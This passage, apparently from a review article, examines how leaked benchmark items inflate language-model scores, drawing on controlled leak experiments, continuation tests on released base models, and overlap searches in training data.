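After post-training, the contaminated model scored higher in all four pairs, which would happen by chance about one time in 16. This agreement is stronger evidence than any single gap. Counting each method and benchmark as separate evidence would overstate the certainty, because the results for each pair all come from the same two pretraining runs. The experiment makes it plausible that a leak's effect on scores can return after fading, but confirming this would require repeated runs.

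### Fine-tuning that weakens memorization

In their MATH experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning can also disturb what a model has memorized. They fine-tuned their contaminated models on MATH's separate training problems and measured the loss on the leaked test problems. The loss fell for models trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set, did not change for those trained on 10, and rose for models trained on more than 10.

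They then measured the loss on altered MATH problems that had appeared in neither pretraining nor fine-tuning. The loss fell in 14 of 17 combinations of model size and number of copies, by up to 2.8. A fall of 2.8 makes the correct tokens about 16 times as probable on average (e^2.8). The models had learned something about MATH problems in general, but those trained on many copies had lost part of the solutions they had memorized.

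The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain why fine-tuning seems to have opposite effects.

| | Kocyigit and Yildirim | Schaeffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, already pretrained | 34 to 344 million parameters, trained from scratch |
| Leak | 5 copies near the start of continued pretraining | up to 3,162 copies throughout pretraining |
| Clean text before fine-tuning | at least 23 billion tokens | very little after the last copies |
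| Measure | accuracy compared with a clean twin | loss before and after fine-tuning |

The results for low contamination do not conflict. Five copies fall in the range where Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered the loss. They found that it raised the loss only in models that had memorized the test set well. For these models, fine-tuning was the first stretch of training without the leaked problems. The models that Kocyigit and Yildirim fine-tuned had already gone through such a stretch, and the forgetting that comes with it, during continued pretraining.

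Model size matters because fine-tuning can bring out an ability only if the model already has it. Kocyigit and Yildirim's models could already solve some of the problems, so making the right answer slightly more likely could change the result. Schaeffer and colleagues' models solved almost no MATH problems except by reciting the solutions.

A contaminated model can also keep its advantage over a clean one when its loss rises. Suppose that fine-tuning raises its loss from 0.001 to 0.05 while the clean model's loss falls from 3.6 to 2. The contaminated model still predicts the solutions far better. Its score may nevertheless fall sharply, because the chance of reproducing a 200-token solution by sampling drops from about 82% to one in 22,000. The change in loss alone therefore cannot show how much score inflation is left.

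Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that a fall in test accuracy after fine-tuning may be a good sign, because it could mean that the model is losing memorized answers. That is reasonable for models that can only recite, but a more capable model's accuracy could also fall because the fine-tuning data are poor or too different from the test. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite an experiment with code models by Yang and colleagues. Leaking tasks together with their solutions raised scores substantially when the models were tested right after pretraining, but had only a limited effect when they were fine-tuned first.

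### Test questions in the fine-tuning data

Leaked items can have a much larger effect when they appear in the fine-tuning data. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) leaked six benchmarks into the fine-tuning data of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. Five consist mainly of maths problems, and three of these come from the American competitions AIME and AMC. The sixth, GPQA Diamond, has graduate-level science questions. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B generated the solutions, so the leaked text included complete chains of reasoning.

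In one experiment, Wang and colleagues compared three sets of fine-tuning data. The averages are the percentage of correct answers across the six benchmarks.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15,000 | 42.47 |
| 10,000 clean examples and three repetitions of all six benchmarks | 13,735 | 53.27 |
| Clean | 1.2 million | 61.18 |

The contaminated model scored 10.8 points higher than the model fine-tuned on the 15,000 clean examples, even though the contaminated set was smaller. On GPQA Diamond and one of the maths tests, it also outperformed the model fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples. The gains from the leak ranged from nothing on AMC 2023 to 18 points on AIME 2025. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than 3 points.

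Three repetitions had a larger effect here than five copies did in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment. The leaked examples made up 27% of the fine-tuning data, and the model had no further training in which to forget them. They also included solutions in the form the model would use on the test. The model still answered only about half the questions correctly. Three repetitions were evidently too few for it to memorize most of the long solutions, and some solutions were wrong because Wang and colleagues leaked an incorrect one whenever QwQ-32B failed a question in all 64 attempts.

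All the test questions had leaked, so some of the gain may come from practice on these kinds of problems rather than memory of particular answers. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues leaked a random half of each benchmark and then trained the models further with GRPO. The next table gives the average scores. The Llama model has 8 billion parameters, and its fine-tuning data contained nine copies of each leaked question, while Qwen's contained three.

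| Model and fine-tuning data | Before RL | After clean RL | After RL with leaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clean | 38.41 | 40.53 | 39.72 |
| Qwen, with leak | 47.23 | 45.55 | 44.96 |
| Llama, clean | 33.25 | 35.37 | 37.59 |
| Llama, with leak | 40.68 | 41.68 | 38.99 |

Before reinforcement learning, the leak had raised the average score by 8.8 points in Qwen and 7.4 in Llama. Llama gained less even though it was trained on more copies of the leaked data, but the two models also differ in design, and Llama had three times as much clean fine-tuning data.

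Clean reinforcement learning reduced the inflation but did not remove it. Wang and colleagues report that 7.1 points remained in Qwen, but they compared the contaminated model after reinforcement learning with a clean model that had not gone through it. Compared with a clean model that had, the gap is 5.0 points in Qwen and 6.3 in Llama. Kocyigit and Yildirim, in contrast, found that GRPO widened the gap. The effect of their leak had already faded by then, while the leak in Wang and colleagues' study was still fresh. The differences of one to four points between stages could also be noise.

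Wang and colleagues also continued fine-tuning the contaminated Qwen model on clean data for four more epochs (passes over the data). Its average score rose slightly, from 47.23 to 47.52, and they conclude that the model did not forget the leak. But the clean model might also have improved with four more epochs, so some of the inflation could have disappeared without lowering the contaminated model's score.

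In a further experiment, they gave finished reasoning models a last round of fine-tuning on half the questions, with no clean examples. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model based on Qwen gained 2.7 points, and the 14-billion-parameter version gained 9.4. This is consistent with a stronger effect in larger models, but DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama gained 11.8 points. With clean examples mixed in, the Llama-based model gained 6.9 points, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower than it had before the fine-tuning.

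### Leaked questions in reinforcement learning

Leaking questions during reinforcement learning made no consistent difference to scores. With the clean Qwen model as the starting point, runs with leaked questions ended 0.8 points below runs without them. Llama runs with leaked questions ended 2.2 points above those without when the fine-tuning data were clean, but 2.7 points below when the fine-tuning data already contained the leak. Changes in both directions suggest random variation. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 have only 30 problems each but together make up a third of the average, so a single problem can shift the average by more than half a point.

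The way GRPO works may explain the weak effect. In fine-tuning, the model trains on a written solution even if it could not have solved the question itself. In GRPO, the leak consists of the question and a program that checks the answer. If all of the model's attempts at a question fail, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the leaked answer. The same happens if all of them succeed, but then the score on that question could not have risen anyway. The leak can therefore help only with questions that the model sometimes answers correctly.

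The runs were also short. Wang and colleagues repeated each leaked question twice, mixed them with 4,096 clean ones and trained on the mixture once. They note that developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning for thousands of steps. The experiment does not rule out that a model trained on the same questions many times could learn to favour the answers that earn a reward.

### Exact copies and rewritten questions

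When test items leak into fine-tuning data, scores can also rise on items that did not leak. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct, a newer OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, on half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. They used either exact copies or "semantic duplicates" of the test items. A semantic duplicate looks different from the test item, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, as with a programming task that has a new description but needs the same algorithm.

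The benchmarks were MuSR (here, murder mysteries that take several steps of reasoning to solve), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), and MBPP. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning for the training examples. The table shows the gains over the model before fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Benchmark and training items | Leaked half | Held-out half |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | about 20 | about 20 |
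| MuSR, semantic duplicates | about 20 | about 20 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 17 | 2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 9 | 7 |

On MuSR, the model gained as much on unseen mysteries as on leaked ones, so comparing leaked with held-out items would not have revealed the gain. On MBPP, exact copies mostly raised scores on the leaked half of the tasks, while semantic duplicates raised scores almost equally on both halves.

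Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test set, word for word, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, an error that the model's developers have since fixed. The model's starting score on ZebraLogic therefore already reflected exposure to test data. Fine-tuning on exact copies still raised the score considerably, so the earlier exposure had left much room for improvement. Semantic duplicates of the puzzles hardly helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score.

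Spiesberger and colleagues call the gains on held-out items shallow generalization, because scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise. To check whether any similar text would help, they also fine-tuned the model on the non-duplicate training texts most similar to the benchmark items. This did not raise the scores, which supports their view that the duplicates themselves mattered.

The evidence that the gains were shallow is less convincing. For MuSR, the related benchmark was TrueDetective, on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, compared with about 24% for guessing. A model that can barely do a test may not improve on it even if its reasoning has improved. For ZebraLogic, the related benchmark consisted of science questions, which require different skills. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP tasks clearly raised the score on HumanEval, the closest match to MBPP, so the model may have learned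 something useful about programming.

In these experiments, the model trained on little besides duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues also mixed semantic duplicates of MuSR items into 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. Compared with fine-tuning on clean examples only, this raised scores on held-out MuSR items by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and two newer Qwen models. At this lower rate of duplicates, semantic duplicates raised held-out scores at least about as much as exact copies did.

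They describe a rate of 4 duplicates of a test item in every 10,000 training examples as realistic. But they leaked 125 items at that rate, so duplicates made up 500 of the 10,000 examples, or 5%. They also estimated the rate from MBPP, whose simple tasks, such as flattening a nested list, often appear in ordinary code. For MuSR, they found no duplicates in Olmo 3's post-training data or in the sample of its pretraining data. The experiment shows how such a leak would affect a MuSR score, but not that developers' data normally contain one.

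## Released models whose exposure history is unknown

Unlike the researchers in the controlled experiments, outsiders studying most released models don't know which test items leaked into the training data, how often they appeared or when. They have to infer this from the model's behaviour or from the training text, if the developer shares it.

### Models that write out other test questions

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* applies a continuation test to four base models, which are models without post-training. Evaluators usually show a base model a few solved examples, ask a test question, and cut off the output once the model has answered. The continuation test lets it go on:

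1. Give the model three to eight solved examples and one test question.
2. Let it write until it reaches a fixed length, between 256 and 4,096 tokens depending on the benchmark.
3. Compare what it writes with the rest of the test set, leaving out everything that was in the prompt.
4. Count an item as leaked if the model has reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the correct answer, ignoring only capitals and spacing.

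For HumanEval, the model must also reproduce the benchmark's own solution; a different working program doesn't count. Older tests often give the model the first half of a question and check whether it can complete the rest, which it can sometimes do by guessing. This test's prompt contains no part of the item, so a complete match is much stronger evidence of exposure.

The four models come from Baidu (ERNIE), Xiaomi (MiMo), Tencent (Hy3) and DeepSeek. The table shows the percentage of test items that each model wrote out. OpenBookQA contains school science questions, GPQA-Main contains graduate-level science questions, and MATH-500 is a subset of MATH.

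| Benchmark | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3 | 73.8 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GSM8K | 80.1 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| GPQA-Main | 34.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WinoGrande | 14.4 | 13.8 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| MMLU | 6.9 | 0.5 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| MATH-500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The WinoGrande matches are weak evidence of a leak, because a model given one sentence of a pair in its prompt can write the other without having trained on it.

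A zero doesn't show that the training data were clean either. On MMLU, the output ended after 256 tokens, which left room for only a few more questions. The test also works best if the model was trained on the test set as a continuous list. ERNIE often reproduced the questions in their original order. In Hubble and in Bordt and colleagues' experiments, each leaked item was a separate document at a random position, so the training data didn't link one test question to the next. The continuation test might detect no leak in those models, even where the leak had raised accuracy by 40 points.

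### From recitation to repeated or late exposure

The controlled experiments make it plausible that ERNIE was trained on HumanEval and GSM8K many times, or late in its training. This is an inference, because the audit did not measure the number of copies or when they appeared in training.

Carlini and colleagues found that models rarely reproduced text that was duplicated only a few times in the training data. Schaeffer and colleagues' small models needed around 100 copies before they could recite solutions to MATH problems. Timing also matters, since the Hubble model that saw test items only in the first quarter of training did not retain them, even with 256 copies.

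However, all those models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models tend to memorize from fewer copies. The continuation test also gives each item many chances to appear. The researchers used every test question as a prompt, and for HumanEval they drew four outputs per problem under several prompt formats. An item counts if it appears once, so coverage can be high even if the model rarely reproduces any particular item.

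Recitation also can't show whether a model saw many scattered copies or a few late ones, or whether a leak was deliberate or accidental. MiMo wrote out most of HumanEval but little of the other tests, possibly because HumanEval is copied more often in public code. This explanation is less convincing for ERNIE, whose leak covers several unrelated tests. To calibrate the method, someone would have to plant whole test files in training data a known number of times and at known points in training, then check how much of them the model writes out.

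Other traces are even harder to interpret. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports contamination scores on MATH of 26.3% to 70.8% for four small released models, compared with about 15% for Pythia-1.4B, and infers that their pretraining data included part of MATH. It also claims that the models solve many test problems from memory, which may be why its new reasoning methods helped little on MATH and GSM8K. This second claim needs more evidence than the first, because a model can retain traces of a problem without needing them to solve it, and any new method has little room to raise scores when models already solve most of a test.

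### Why the Anti-Hack drop is not score inflation

The audit estimates how much the leaks matter by recalculating each score with every detected item marked wrong and the total number of items unchanged. The result is called the Anti-Hack score. These are the averages over 20 benchmarks.

| Model | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |
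| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. But the audit goes too far in presenting the drop as what a score owes to leaked items, because a model could have solved many of those items anyway. The difference is easy to see in two formulas:

Anti-Hack drop = share of items leaked × accuracy on them

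score inflation = share of items leaked × (accuracy on them − accuracy on them without the leak)

Suppose 80% of a test leaks, and a model would solve 90% of the leaked items with or without the leak. The Anti-Hack drop is then 72 points, but the score inflation is zero. The drop is therefore only an upper limit on the inflation from detected items. Total inflation could exceed the drop if some leaked items escaped detection.

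On OpenBookQA, ERNIE's score falls from 98.6% to 14.2%, yet DeepSeek's model scored 95.8% and Tencent's 94.8% with no detected leak. HumanEval+ has the same 164 problems as HumanEval, with stricter tests and, in many cases, different reference solutions. ERNIE wrote out nearly all the problems, but gave the HumanEval+ solution for only 6.1% of them. Its Anti-Hack score is 3.7% on HumanEval and 78.7% on HumanEval+, so the result depends on which reference solution the researchers compared with its output, even though the exposure is largely the same.

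Even the small drops need careful interpretation, because about a third of DeepSeek's 1.5-point drop comes from WinoGrande, where the audit does not treat the matches as evidence of a leak.

A rough alternative is to compare accuracy on the detected items with accuracy on the rest. The next table gives this comparison, using figures calculated from the published scores and coverage. The last column is the full score minus accuracy on the rest, which estimates how much the detected items raised the score.

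| Model and benchmark | Accuracy on detected items | Accuracy on the rest | Anti-Hack drop | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE, GPQA-Main | 76% | 50% | 26 | 9 |
| ERNIE, GSM8K | 92% | 87% | 74 | 5 |
| ERNIE, OpenBookQA | 99% | 97% | 84 | 1 |
| MiMo, HumanEval | 99% | 98% | 73 | 1 |

ERNIE's scores on GPQA-Main are the clearest sign of inflation. It scored 26 points higher on the detected items than on the rest, a gap too large to be chance. Its 50% on the rest is close to the 48 to 51% that the other three models scored on the whole test. The leak was larger on the easier tests, but scores there had less room to rise.

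These estimates of the gain could be too low if the remaining items include leaked ones that the test missed, or too high if the detected items are easier than the others.

### Overlap searches in the training text

Developers were already making such comparisons in 2020, but they found leaked items by searching their training text. Outsiders can seldom do this because the developers of most recent closed models don't share the text, as *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) points out.

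*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI estimated the effect of leaked test data on GPT-3's scores. The developers flagged every test item that shared a run of 8 to 13 words with the training data, then compared the score on the whole benchmark with the score on the unflagged items. On DROP and PIQA, they flagged around 90% of the items, and the estimated gain was between 3 and 7 points. On some other benchmarks the estimate was negative, in one case by almost 10 points. Leaks are unlikely to have lowered a score that much, so the flagged items were probably harder, or the unflagged ones were too few for a reliable comparison.

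Later developers changed the matching rules. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers warn that an item can look contaminated because its phrases appear in many unrelated documents, even if the model never saw them together. They found signs that contamination raised scores only on HellaSwag and the humanities part of MMLU, with a larger gain in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimates gains of about 8 points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag.

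Singh and colleagues compared four matching rules on 13 benchmarks. They tested seven models, four from the first Llama generation (7 to 65 billion parameters) and three Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion), and searched the training text of both families. Their measure is the same as in the last column of the table above:

estimated gain = score on all items − score on unflagged items

The best rule overall counted only the longest continuous match in each item, which avoids the problem of scattered phrases. For the largest Llama model, the estimated gain was 18 points on HumanEval, 25 on BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. For the Pythia models, which are smaller, the estimated gains ranged from about 2 to 8 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that many developers have underestimated contamination because their rules missed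 too many items.

Larger models gained more in about half the combinations of model and benchmark. The larger Llama models gained more on GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and MMLU, but less on TriviaQA (factual questions), HellaSwag, COPA (a small test of cause and effect) and PIQA. They scored highest on the last four, so Singh and colleagues suspect that they had little room to improve there. Bordt and colleagues' compute-optimal models showed the same ceiling effect at 144 copies.

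### Why overlapping items may score higher anyway

The estimated gain may partly reflect differences in difficulty, because questions about well-known subjects are likely both to share phrases with web pages and to be easy. On HellaSwag and PIQA, where the evaluation program compares the probabilities of whole answers, common phrases in the correct answer can raise its probability even if they come from unrelated training text.

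An example from Singh and colleagues shows how little text can count as a match. A GSM8K question asks how many wheels remain after someone assembles 57 cars and 73 motorcycles. The longest match in the training data was "cars and 73 motorcycles", preceded by a different number. Only the two larger of the four Llama models solved the question. Singh and colleagues think the match probably helped them, but the phrase doesn't contain the answer or any step towards it, and larger models are better at arithmetic anyway.

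The way Singh and colleagues chose their settings could also exaggerate the gains. For each model and benchmark, they looked for the threshold that gave the most significant difference in score between all items and unflagged ones. Trying many thresholds raises the chance that one produces a difference by luck. They acknowledge that searching through unsuitable rules could favour those that flag easy items, but think such a rule is unlikely to work across many benchmarks.

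They also report that requiring more than one match in the corpus missed items with a real gain, and conclude that even one occurrence matters. This doesn't measure the effect of a single copy, because their rules count short runs of tokens. One match may be only a fragment of a question, and the same question may appear elsewhere in a form the search misses. In the controlled experiments, one copy added at most a few points on average, and often no detectable amount.

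Singh and colleagues suggest removing the flagged text and retraining the model to see whether the score falls. Jiang and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-2-small, but the results were inconclusive.

### Copies in the final training mix

An overlap search doesn't distinguish test data seen on the first day of training from test data seen on the last, though their effects on the score could differ greatly. If Bordt and colleagues' weight-decay estimate is right, Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten most of what it learned in the first tenth of its training.

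The number of copies is also uncertain, even when developers remove duplicates. For Llama 3, Meta removed near-duplicate documents and any line that appeared more than six times in each batch of 30 million documents. A test question quoted on otherwise different pages could therefore remain in the training data many times.

Late leaks are a particular concern because developers often finish pretraining on a special mix of data. In this stage, called annealing, Meta lowered Llama 3's learning rate and gave it more high-quality text, especially code and mathematics. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also describes using short annealing runs of 40 billion tokens to judge new datasets. A test item that appears once in such a run makes up almost 400 times as large a share of the training text as one that appears once in the full 15.6 trillion tokens, and little clean text follows it.

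The falling learning rate has the opposite effect, and the translation and Hubble experiments gave conflicting results on whether a late leak has more effect than one spread over the training run. The effect of a leak during annealing could therefore be strong, but its size is hard to predict.

### Practice on a task without its test items

Meta also tested adding the training sets of GSM8K and MATH to the annealing data. These sets contain problems similar to the test items, but not the items themselves. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K's validation problems and 6.4% on MATH's, while the 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. Meta left benchmark training sets out of the annealing data for the released models.

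Meta's researchers attribute the difference to the larger model's stronger reasoning, which they say makes practice on similar problems unnecessary. Limited room for improvement may also have contributed on GSM8K, where the finished 405B model scored 96.8%, but it is a weaker explanation for MATH, where that model scored 73.8%. In many of the experiments with leaked test items, larger models gained more. The two findings are consistent because practice teaches a method that a large model may already know, while a leaked item supplies an answer that it may not know.

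Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied such practice in 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, unlike training on test items. To compare older and newer models that had used different amounts of computation, they fitted:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

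*C* is the pretraining computation, *c* is the point at which scores rise above chance, and *r* is the chance score. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much higher the newer models score on average than older ones with equal computation. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each test and was no longer significant. The older models gained much more from the fine-tuning, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

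Memorized test items could also have produced the original gap, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. When the evaluation program compared the probabilities of whole answers, newer models had almost no advantage. When the models had to choose a letter, as on MMLU, the newer ones led by 11 to 12 points. The questions were the same in both formats, so the lead is more likely to come from familiarity with the format than from better recall of the questions.

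This is good evidence about the average difference between two generations of models, but it can't rule out contamination in an individual model. A few heavily contaminated models would hardly change θ. All the models in the study are also older than the four in the continuation test.

Practice and exposure are just as hard to tell apart in tests with altered tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two newer models on 89 programming tasks, both in their original form and with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% on the changed versions, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both models may have practised on similar tasks or been trained on the originals, or the changes may have made the tasks harder.

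The same researchers found more specific evidence on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents whose grading tests are hidden from the model. An automatic judge found that Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output included grading rules missing from its instructions in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In a music task, it listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Standard choral ranges are widely known, so the model could have guessed them. Less predictable rules would be stronger evidence that the model had been trained on the hidden tests.
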